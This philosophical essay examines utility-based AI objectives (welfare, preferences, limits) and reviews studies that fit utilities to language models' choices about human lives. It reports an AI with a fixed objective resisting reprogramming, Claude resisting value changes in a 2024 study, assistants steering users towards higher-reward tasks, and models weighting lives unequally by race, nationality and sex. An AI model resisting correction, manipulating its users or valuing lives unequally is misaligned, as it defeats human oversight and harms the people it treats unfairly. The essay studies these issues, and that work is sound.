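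Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, warns that the vocabulary of AI makes it easy to overlook a moral choice. Engineers talk about utility functions and value functions, and then about "beneficial" or "value-aligned" AI. The mathematical sense of "utility" comes to stand for the moral one. Designers who meant only to use some mathematics may then commit to a moral theory they would reject if they thought about it.

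An economic model shows how little the mathematics settles. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe a powerful AI that maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) dt,

which adds up the utility u of consumption C over all future time and, if ρ is positive, gives later utility less weight. If C is human consumption, the AI serves people. If C is paperclips, as in a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI puts all energy and materials into paperclips and people die, although it has no hostility to them. Both AIs maximise the same formula.

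Roff thinks that "utility" means the same thing in both uses, because decision theorists inherited the idea from Bentham. She concludes that a reinforcement learner reasons like a utilitarian who wants each act to produce as much pleasure as possible. The paperclip example counts against this, because a reward for making paperclips is not pleasure that anyone feels. The word's meaning can differ between the two uses even if decision theorists did inherit the idea from Bentham.

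But Roff is right that the mathematics isn't neutral. Reinforcement learning usually scores a history by adding up a reward for each step:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T),

where s is the state of the world and a is the system's action. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that such a sum can't easily express the value of keeping a promise. Today's reward takes no account of what the system promised last week unless the designers build a record of the promise into the state.

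### Maximising welfare

The most obvious objective is human welfare, which places value in states of affairs. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that maximises total welfare, average welfare, or the welfare of whoever is worst off. They expect the outcomes to differ vastly if the AI can redistribute goods and control population size. To maximise total welfare, it would create an enormous population with lives barely worth living. To maximise average welfare, it would keep the population small, by "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". To maximise the welfare of the worst off, it would take from the rich until everyone had the same.

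Here is how each version scores three changes:

| Change | Total | Average | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace ten people at 80 with ten others at 90 | 800 to 900 | 80 to 90 | 80 to 90 |
| Remove the person at 30 from a group at 90, 90 and 30 | 210 to 180 | 70 to 90 | 30 to 90 |
| Replace ten people at 90 with 1,000 at 1 | 900 to 1,000 | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

All three scores rise when the AI replaces ten people with ten happier ones, because none of the scores depends on who has the welfare. Chappell's utilitarian would at least regret each of the ten deaths for that person's sake. But a machine that ranked outcomes the same way would make the same replacement, whether or not it had anything like regret.

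Designers could stop the AI from killing the person at 30 by still including her in the average, at 0, after she dies. Killing her would then lower the average from 70 to 60. This fix doesn't help with decisions about whom to create. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, notes that maximising the average can favour adding people in torment over adding people with good lives. Suppose there are 1,000 people at 90. Adding 1,000 more at 89 lowers the average to 89.5, while adding one person at −100 lowers it only to about 89.8.

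An AI also needs some measurable stand-in for welfare, and this can be too narrow. In an example from Growiec and Prettner, people need two kinds of goods, but the designers forget to include one of them, say oxygen or fresh water, in the objective. Supplying the forgotten good uses resources and adds nothing to the score, so the AI cuts it to the minimum. If nobody yet knows how to produce one good without the other, the AI supplies both until the technology exists, and until then its behaviour gives people no warning that its objective is wrong. A stand-in can also be too broad, for instance if it counts a new and deadly addictive drug as consumption.

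*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) recounts a dispute over Hibbard's 2002 proposal that future AI should maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a system that measured happiness by smiling faces might fill the universe with tiny smileys. Hibbard and others objected that confusing smileys with happiness would hardly be a sign of intelligence. But the system could know that smileys aren't happy people and still make them, because its objective counts smiles.

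Even if an AI could measure pleasure perfectly, maximising the total wouldn't protect any particular person. In an essay on how AI and humans with different values should treat one another, Joe Carlsmith observes that human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. A sufficiently powerful AI that maximised only total pleasure would have reason to use our atoms for something that produced more of it. The people whose atoms it used would be no better off than if it had turned them into paperclips.

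### Satisfying preferences

Designers could instead leave people to decide what matters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. In this design, value depends on the valuers, much as Perry thought. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to write down everything people care about, which Heylighen doubts anyone could do. Even a shopper with only 24 criteria would struggle to score each product on all of them, and couldn't say whether sustainability mattered three times as much as safety or one and a half times.

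The machine has to work out people's preferences from what they do. A common method is to assume that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility to her. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably she picks the best option. If β is 1 and she has two options with utilities of 2 and 1, she picks the better one about 73 percent of the time. The machine can infer the utilities from many such choices.

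The method treats mistakes as random noise, but people make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging very small probabilities. A system that doesn't allow for this will interpret some of their mistakes as wishes. In principle, the same behaviour could come from someone who pursues her goals fairly well or from someone who wants the opposite and always fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which makes the second interpretation much less plausible.

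Suppose the AI reads everyone's wishes correctly. Ben wants ten things, the AI can easily provide four of them, and its score is the share of his wishes that come true. It could work on the other six or persuade him to stop wanting them, which would raise the score from 40 to 100 percent at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar incentive for an AI assistant that adds up its rewards across tasks. If booking a trip brings a reward of 10 and helping with a landlord's complaint brings 4, the assistant gains by steering its user towards travel.

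If the AI scores outcomes by the wishes Ben has now, it gains nothing by giving him new ones. But if he takes up painting and comes to care about different things, the AI will go on serving his old wishes, and may even have a reason to keep him from changing. Another proposal is to satisfy the preferences he would have if he were better informed. This works when he changes his mind because he has learned something, but not when he becomes a different sort of person, since neither set of preferences is then better informed. The AI could count his past, present and future wishes together, but its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each. It would be better to forbid only illegitimate influence, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it isn't obvious how to tell which influence is legitimate.

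Dina's case shows why the distinction can't rest on preferences alone. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adapt their wishes to what they can get. If Dina no longer hopes for freedom, an AI that satisfies her preferences has little reason to free her. Telling her what freedom is like might change her preferences, just as persuading Ben to want less would change his. We approve of telling Dina because freedom would be good for her whatever she now wants.

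Other people's preferences are a further danger to her. Suppose that she wants to be free with a strength of 100, and that 99 others each want her to remain a slave with a strength of 2. The total is 198 against 100, so she stays a slave. Only her own preference protects her, and a newborn slave doesn't have one. If the AI counted only what people want for their own lives, it would exclude the contempt of the 99, but also Dina's concern for her daughter. To exclude the contempt and keep the concern, designers need a moral standard that isn't just another preference.

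They must also decide whose preferences to include. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned if its goals fit those of the person or organisation operating it, and socially aligned if they also take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer builds a system to keep users engaged on a social network, learns that it greatly increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system is directly aligned because it does what he wants. A system that helps Dina's owner get more work out of her is directly aligned for the same reason.

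### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even a perfect record of everyone's preferences would be the wrong target. We learn very little from knowing that someone prefers A to B. People arrive at their preferences by applying richer ideas, such as honesty, beauty and health, and deciding how much each should count. Sometimes they can't decide. For example, someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom might find neither option better. Experiments suggest that people do have such gaps in their preferences.

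An AI that acts for someone needs to know the reasons for her preferences, because it has to extend those preferences to cases it hasn't seen. Suppose Carla turned down a job in the next town. If she disliked the journey, she would probably accept an offer to do the same job from home, but she wouldn't if she thought the employer dishonest. A defender of utility functions could reply that a function can represent her ranking of jobs without recording the values behind it. But the AI couldn't work out from that ranking alone whether she would want the job from home.

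Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its role. A good assistant admits that it may not know what its user wants. If the user faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train AI this way but describe it differently. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want such answers for themselves.

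The strongest reply is that these standards still depend on preferences, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them, and what people will agree to depends on what they want. But an agreement can use preferences differently from a sum. The 99 can outweigh Dina in a sum, but they can't make her agree to be a slave. This protection depends on giving her a place in the negotiation, which her own society wouldn't have done. A newborn couldn't use such a place, so somebody has to judge that newborns count before the negotiation starts.

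Supporters of adding up preferences also apply Harsanyi's theorem to the AI's own ranking of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a rational AI must satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and note that the theorem also requires everyone to agree about probabilities. Common practice doesn't follow the theorem. Developers pool ratings from many people, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With only two options, this is majority rule, so two people with a slight preference outvote one who desperately wants the other option.

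### Keeping several objectives open

Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as one that allocates doctors' time, shouldn't have a single utility function at all. He starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that some attractive principles about populations can't all be true. The simplest can be illustrated with four populations:

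1. A million people at 100.
2. The same million at 101, and a billion others at 1.
3. All 1.001 billion people at 2.
4. All 1.001 billion people at 3.

The second population seems no worse than the first, because the original million are better off and the others have lives worth living. The third is at least as good as the second if a billion extra people are enough for equality to outweigh the loss to the million. The fourth is better than the third because everyone in it is better off. But many people think that a population of flourishing lives can be at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so the first should be at least as good as the fourth. These judgments form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. Eckersley adds that learning from human feedback won't help, since people who compare two populations at a time may well give these same answers.

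He proposes that the AI should leave some comparisons open, or attach probabilities to them. He proves that leaving only one comparison open is never enough, because any three of the four judgments above imply an answer to the remaining comparison. Probabilities don't remove the conflict either, because every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgments. The probabilities of violating each judgment must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a circle of n judgments, at least one must be 1/n or more.

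The result depends on how the AI uses these probabilities. Suppose it considers total and average welfare equally likely to be the right objective, and gives each score half the weight. Ten people at 90 then score ½ × 900 + ½ × 90 = 495, while 1,000 people at 1 score ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1 = 500.5. The AI has a single utility function again, and it ranks the 1,000 lives barely worth living above the ten good ones. Eckersley points out that any such mixture of a total and an average gives this kind of result once the larger population is big enough.

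He prefers rules such as acting only when one option is sufficiently likely to be best, and otherwise asking a human. Leaving the question open works well only when there is time to settle it. If the AI were steering the boat and couldn't compare the two rocks, it might wait for an answer until everyone drowned. He also mentions choosing at random, which would amount to tossing Taurek's coin.

Uncertainty may also make an AI easier to correct. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI with a fixed objective will resist attempts to change it. If the AI expects to score 100 by its present objective when left alone, but only 60 if people reprogram it, it has a reason to stop them. An AI that is unsure of its objective can treat the correction as information about what it should be doing. Eckersley conjectures more generally that powerful AIs that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly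 always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones won't unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives.

An AI's uncertainty about its objective protects people only if some of the objectives it takes seriously give them weight. If an AI were unsure whether its goal was to make paperclips or staples, people would be in the way of both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different use for open comparisons, based on Thornley's work. An assistant could have complete preferences about how to carry out each task but none about which tasks it gets. It would then gain nothing by steering its user away from the landlord and towards travel. They admit it is unclear how to train such preferences into large systems. The proposal also removes only the incentive to manipulate. An assistant with no preference between steering the user and leaving her alone has no reason to avoid steering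 her.

### Limits

A rule against manipulation would supply the missing reason. Roff recommends that AI researchers borrow such limits from moral philosophers, who have long used them to rule out the worst results of maximising. She also suggests a "trump" value, such as fairness, to decide between conflicting objectives, and rewards that stop growing once a system has received enough. Limits fit the view that value belongs to persons, who are owed respect whatever their welfare adds to a total. The AI would treat them as side constraints in Nozick's sense and apply them before it compared any scores.

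A ban on killing would stop an AI that maximises average welfare from killing the person whose welfare is 30. But it wouldn't stop the AI from turning off her heating, and if she froze to death, the average would still rise from 70 to 90. The designers could add a duty to look after people, but heating and medicine are limited, so the AI would still need a good score for weighing one person's needs against another's.

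Carlsmith makes a related distinction between the fear that AI will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments and the fear that a future shaped by its values will be worthless. Limits deal mainly with the first fear. He imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to fill their garages with paperclips. A liberal would leave them alone, as she would stamp collectors, even if she thought they could use their money better. Carlsmith thinks a decent AI should have the same respect for the boundaries of other people's lives. He also thinks most theories of how good the world is can't accommodate this respect, because they evaluate what happens in everyone's garage.

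He accepts that boundaries are hard to draw. Parents may not torture their children, even at home, and some abuses justify interfering in another country. An AI could also respect every boundary and still leave people badly off. It might legally buy land and energy at prices nobody else could afford, until people had little left to live on. The garage owners are no threat because there are few of them and they have only ordinary human powers.

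If developers train an AI on a single reward that combines ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, the AI can trade harmlessness for helpfulness, so harmlessness isn't a limit, however strict the instructions to the raters. For example, an answer that earns 10 for helpfulness and loses 8 for harm scores 2, which is better than the 0 for a refusal. The same happens if the developers keep the ratings separate and then add them up. To make harmlessness a limit, they could discard every answer above a certain level of harm before comparing the rest for helpfulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this method and the stricter one of giving one value lexical priority over another.

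### Whether a paperclip maximiser is a valuer

An AI that satisfies only human preferences ignores any preferences machines may have. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a machine could be a valuer, a being that cares about things for their own sake.

Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which is often the case for a walking robot and hardly ever for a rock. A paperclip maximiser is clearly an agent by this test, and so are companies and governments. Korinek and Balwit call the definition shallow. We can use it to predict what the maximiser will do, but it leaves open whether the maximiser cares about anything.

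Heylighen requires much more. He thinks values began with living things, which have to keep rebuilding themselves or die. An animal without water is in danger whether or not anyone has given it a goal, and it has evolved a drive to find water. Language models, by contrast, produce text for people and take their goals from users' requests. Heylighen concludes that they have no goals of their own and can't suffer.

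This account of how values arose is plausible, but it doesn't show that they couldn't arise in another way. The claim about language models also needs qualifying, because Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, resisted changes to its values. We wouldn't expect this of a system whose goals came only from the latest request, though the resistance doesn't show that Claude cared about the outcome. Heylighen also argues that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function for an open world. If so, a perfect maximiser is impossible, but we can still ask whether a rough one would be a valuer.

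Suppose a machine does everything it can to make paperclips. Moore would say that the machine's effort adds nothing to their value, since a heap of paperclips alone in the universe is worth little or nothing. On Perry's definition the paperclips do have value if a machine can have expectations, because an interest is a course of events governed by an expected outcome. The machine doesn't have to feel anything. Lewis defined values as what we would want to want, so paperclips are not among them. The machine may want to go on wanting paperclips, but only because that will lead to more of them, which is very different from a person endorsing her own desires.

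Korsgaard first argued that things have value because people rationally choose them. A paperclip maximiser works out means skilfully but does not assess whether paperclips are worth making, so it seems to lack the capacity that she and Kant call humanity. Her later argument also covers animals, because things can be good or bad for them. It is hard to see how paperclips are good for the machine, since it would melt itself down to make one more. Theunissen would probably agree, since she takes valuing to involve emotions and speaks of benefits to artifacts only in an extended sense. On these relational views, a universe of paperclips would not be good for anyone, including the machine that made it.

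Carlsmith is more generous. He thinks decent agents give some weight to what others want, even when they find it pointless. If a traveller woke up among peaceful aliens who spent everything on paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness, Carlsmith thinks the traveller should mostly leave them alone. Many people will agree, but perhaps because they imagine the aliens having some inner life. The example is less persuasive if the aliens feel nothing at all.

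Giving machines' preferences equal weight would also let whoever could run the most copies decide what the AI had to do. Growiec and Prettner note that anyone can copy software perfectly at no cost. If each copy of a maximiser counted as much as a person, a million copies would outvote a city of half a million people. Counting only human beings avoids this problem. Species membership is a poor reason for doing so, and it wasn't Kant's. A better reason is that people's lives can go well or badly for them. If this were also true of a machine, it would have a claim to be counted, and its copies could then dominate a sum of welfare in the same way.

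## What language models' choices about human lives show

Developers train a language model such as GPT-4o to continue text and then to give answers that people rate highly. They don't write a utility function into it, but we can ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and look for a utility function that fits its choices, much as we worked out the rescuer's utilities from the risks she would take. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and concluded that value systems have emerged in language models, and that some of them value people's lives very unequally.

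### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave the model two at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the "implied state of the world" it would prefer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the two options. The 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, so they asked about only some and concentrated on pairs that seemed close in utility or included outcomes they had rarely compared.

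The answers show how often a model picks one outcome over another. To turn these frequencies into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The chance of picking x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the means are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If a model picks x in 16 of 20 answers, the top of the fraction should be about 0.84 times the bottom, because Φ(0.84) is about 0.8. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match all the answers, and the means serve as the utilities.

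The distance between two utilities depends on how reliably the model picks one outcome over the other. The rescuer's scale came from gambles, so Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the fitted utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, was close to the average utility of its possible outcomes. The two values were closer in more capable models.

They also looked for circular preferences and found them in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, and predicted them more accurately for larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

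These results are good evidence that the larger models don't answer at random. They are weaker evidence that the models' preferences are complete, because the models had to reply "A" or "B" even if they couldn't compare the options. When the choice was between 3,000 dollars and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was labelled "A". It consistently picked the money when the sum was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues think that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and averaging over both orders did make the utilities fit better. But a preferential gap would produce the same answers. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at 3,000 dollars, one more dollar should make it consistently pick the money. The example changes the sum by thousands, so it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

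### From utilities to exchange rates

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome. For each group X, they fitted a curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm. An exchange rate is the number of people in one group whose utility equals that of a given number in another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

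An invented example shows how to work out a rate by hand. Suppose that a model's fitted utilities are 2.17 for saving one human being, 3.23 for saving 60 human beings, and 2.51 for saving 60 giraffes. We can find how many people are equivalent to the giraffes as follows:

1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so b = 2.17.
2. The logarithm of 60 is about 4.09, so a = (3.23 − 2.17)/4.09, or about 0.26.
3. The giraffes are equivalent to N people if 0.26 × ln(N) + 2.17 = 2.51.
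4. So ln(N) is about 1.31, and N is about 3.7.

Sixty giraffes are therefore equivalent to 3.7 people, which is about 16 giraffes per person. This rate, unlike the ratio of two utilities, doesn't depend on where we set zero. But all the utilities must come from the same fit, because separate fits can have different zeros and units.

The example also shows how a small difference in utility can become a large exchange rate. The curve is so flat that saving 60 people scores only 1.06 more than saving one. If two groups had curves this flat, a gap of 0.6 between them would produce a rate of ten to one. If each outcome also had a variance of 0.5, the model would pick the favoured group in about 72 percent of choices between equal numbers of people. That is a real bias, but a reader who saw only the ten-to-one rate might think the model hardly ever picked the other group.

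The questions are also less clear than the choice between the two rocks. They present the options as "observations about the state of the world" and don't specify that the people in the option not chosen will die. News that ten people in a poor country have recovered from a terminal illness might suggest that medicine there is improving. A model could choose that option for this reason, without ranking those ten lives above ten others.

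### Option order, neutral answers and refusals

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether trivial changes to the questions affected the utilities. They translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the questions. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. Option order mattered when models had no clear preference: GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B".

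Averaging over both orders removes this position bias but can hide how strong it was. Suppose a model picks the Japanese life every time it is option A and 40 percent of the time it is option B. The average is 70 percent, which looks like a clear preference for Japanese lives, but moving the Japanese life from option A to option B lowers the rate by 60 percentage points.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how GPT-4o compares lives when it is allowed to treat them as equal. They asked it to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, using the 11 countries in the original exchange rates. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included that option.

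This is strong evidence that forcing a choice can create the appearance of a ranking, but forced choice doesn't fully explain the exchange rates. If GPT-4o weighted the lives equally and nationality only broke ties, it should always save ten Americans over one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues compared one life with one life, so they didn't test this. They also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves.

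Mazeika and colleagues could reply that the neutral answer is only what GPT-4o has learned to say, since they note that a model may deny favouring any country if asked directly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a separate reason not to rely on such denials. It compares models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour, and finds that the descriptions fit AI assistants in general better than the particular model giving them. But that doesn't make the forced answer more trustworthy, because both answers are outputs and there is no special reason to treat either as what the model really thinks.

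Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave five models 180 questions about cultural values from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's text instead of its number, often changed the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries. In a separate test with job applications, asking a model to explain its reasons before giving a rating changed some of its ratings considerably.

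A model may also decline to choose. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study of trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. In the footbridge version, where the sacrifice means pushing a man into the trolley's path, o3-mini gave no usable answer 89 percent of the time. A utility function fitted to the other 11 percent would leave out the model's most common response. In the same study, GPT-4o endorsed sacrificing one person in the standard case 30 percent of the time, but 14 percent when given the same prompt nine days later.

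### Whether the unequal rates persist

The blogger Arctotherium (2025), in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, ran the exchange-rate experiment on models available in October 2025 and found that most still had unequal rates. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices about curing terminal illness, saving white people counted one eighth as much as saving black people and one eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. GPT-5 weighted other racial groups almost equally but gave white people one twentieth of the weight of the others. All the models except Grok 4 Fast ranked women clearly above men. Grok 4 Fast's rates were roughly equal for both race and sex.

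The rates between countries were much less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued Nigerians, its highest-ranked nationality, only 33 percent more than the French, its lowest. GPT-5 valued people from different countries almost equally, though Arctotherium measured this by asking about deaths, not cures. The choice of measure affects the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people about half as much as others in questions about healthy years of life, and much less than that in questions about terminal illness. In questions about deaths, it ranked people from the Middle East below white people. Arctotherium warns that many answers about deaths were unusable. He also could not afford to have the models reason step by step.

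He prints some of GPT-5 Nano's fitted utilities, which show why we shouldn't read them as amounts of value:

| Outcome | Mean utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving 8 dollars | 0.5865 | 0.0229 |
| Receiving 1 dollar | 0.2652 | 0.0112 |
| One person from the United States dies | −0.0264 | 0.2951 |
| One person from Pakistan dies | −0.0485 | 0.5696 |

GPT-5 Nano's mean utilities for eight dollars and one dollar differ by 0.32, while those for one dollar and an American's death differ by only 0.29. Anyone who took these means at face value would conclude that seven dollars mattered more than whether someone died. Under the Thurstonian formula, the model should pick eight dollars over one about 96 percent of the time, but one dollar over the death only about 70 percent of the time. It should pick the American's death over the Pakistani's about 51 percent of the time, which is hardly a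 preference. GPT-5 Nano is a small model, and Arctotherium notes that small models are less coherent.

Two studies from June 2026 cover newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. They fitted separate utilities for outcomes involving religions, nationalities, animal species and policies, and these predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. This supports the earlier finding that models' choices are coherent, though some of the accuracy may come from easy comparisons, such as between saving many people and saving one.

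Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's utilities change with the task it is doing. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. Each model gave 122,500 answers covering 50 outcomes. The overall ranking was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article.

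For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For rates between lives and money, it was 1.89 times the lowest. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing one utility by another, with "no change" set at zero, so we can't apply these figures directly to the ten-to-one rate from the logarithmic curves. They also found that some models ranked outcomes about human lives more consistently across settings than others. The correlation between a model's rankings in two settings fell as low as 0.42 for Qwen but never below 0.96 for Claude.

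These studies suggest that unequal treatment of groups has persisted in many models, but that there is no single rate at which a model trades one group's lives for another's. None of the studies covers models released after June 2026.

### Whose preferences the numbers represent

A good fit shows that numbers can summarise a model's choices in a certain kind of test. Like any utility function, these numbers represent preferences and don't measure how good the outcomes are. It is also unclear whose preferences they represent. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So the method can find a utility function for a role the model is playing, and the model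 may also be playing a role, that of a helpful assistant, when it answers without such instructions.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) supports another interpretation. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. GPT-5.4 has no salary and won't grow old, so the natural explanation is that it has learned what people tend to want. Its choices about other people's lives could likewise reflect patterns in human writing. A slant in those choices could still do harm, since a model could repeat it when giving advice.

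### Whether a model acts on its ranking

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings motivate models. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a number of people of a given nationality. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Other language models then judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome was at stake.

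The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models to make a serious effort produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time, so they could have done better. They did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work written for no cause.

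This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues whenever it can. But a rescuer might prefer saving Ben to saving Ana and still row equally hard for either. Her preference would show only when she had to choose. Slama and colleagues, whose earlier work Zhou and Ackerman mention, found that models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. So a ranking of lives could affect who gets help even if it doesn't affect how well a model writes.

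### Valuing people for their own sake

Even a model that acted on its ranking might not value people for their own sake. The numbers would be the same if it saved lives because its training had rewarded such answers, just as two people can refuse to kill for different reasons. The questions also treat people as fungible, since they ask about "ten people from Japan" rather than anyone in particular. A model that cared about each person separately, as Chappell thinks Connie should, couldn't show it in its answers. Equal exchange rates wouldn't show that a model values people for their own sake either, since it could be equally indifferent to everyone.

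A good fit also doesn't show that a ranking is right. Dina's owner could give perfectly consistent answers about whose lives to save. Mazeika and colleagues recognise the problem and propose training models to match the judgments of a citizens' assembly. They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, using a simulated assembly in which another language model played six citizens for each question. The trained model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 percent of test questions, up from 73.2 percent. But one could use the same method to train a model to agree with Dina's owner. To prefer the assembly, we need a reason to think its judgments are better, and a good fit doesn't provide one.
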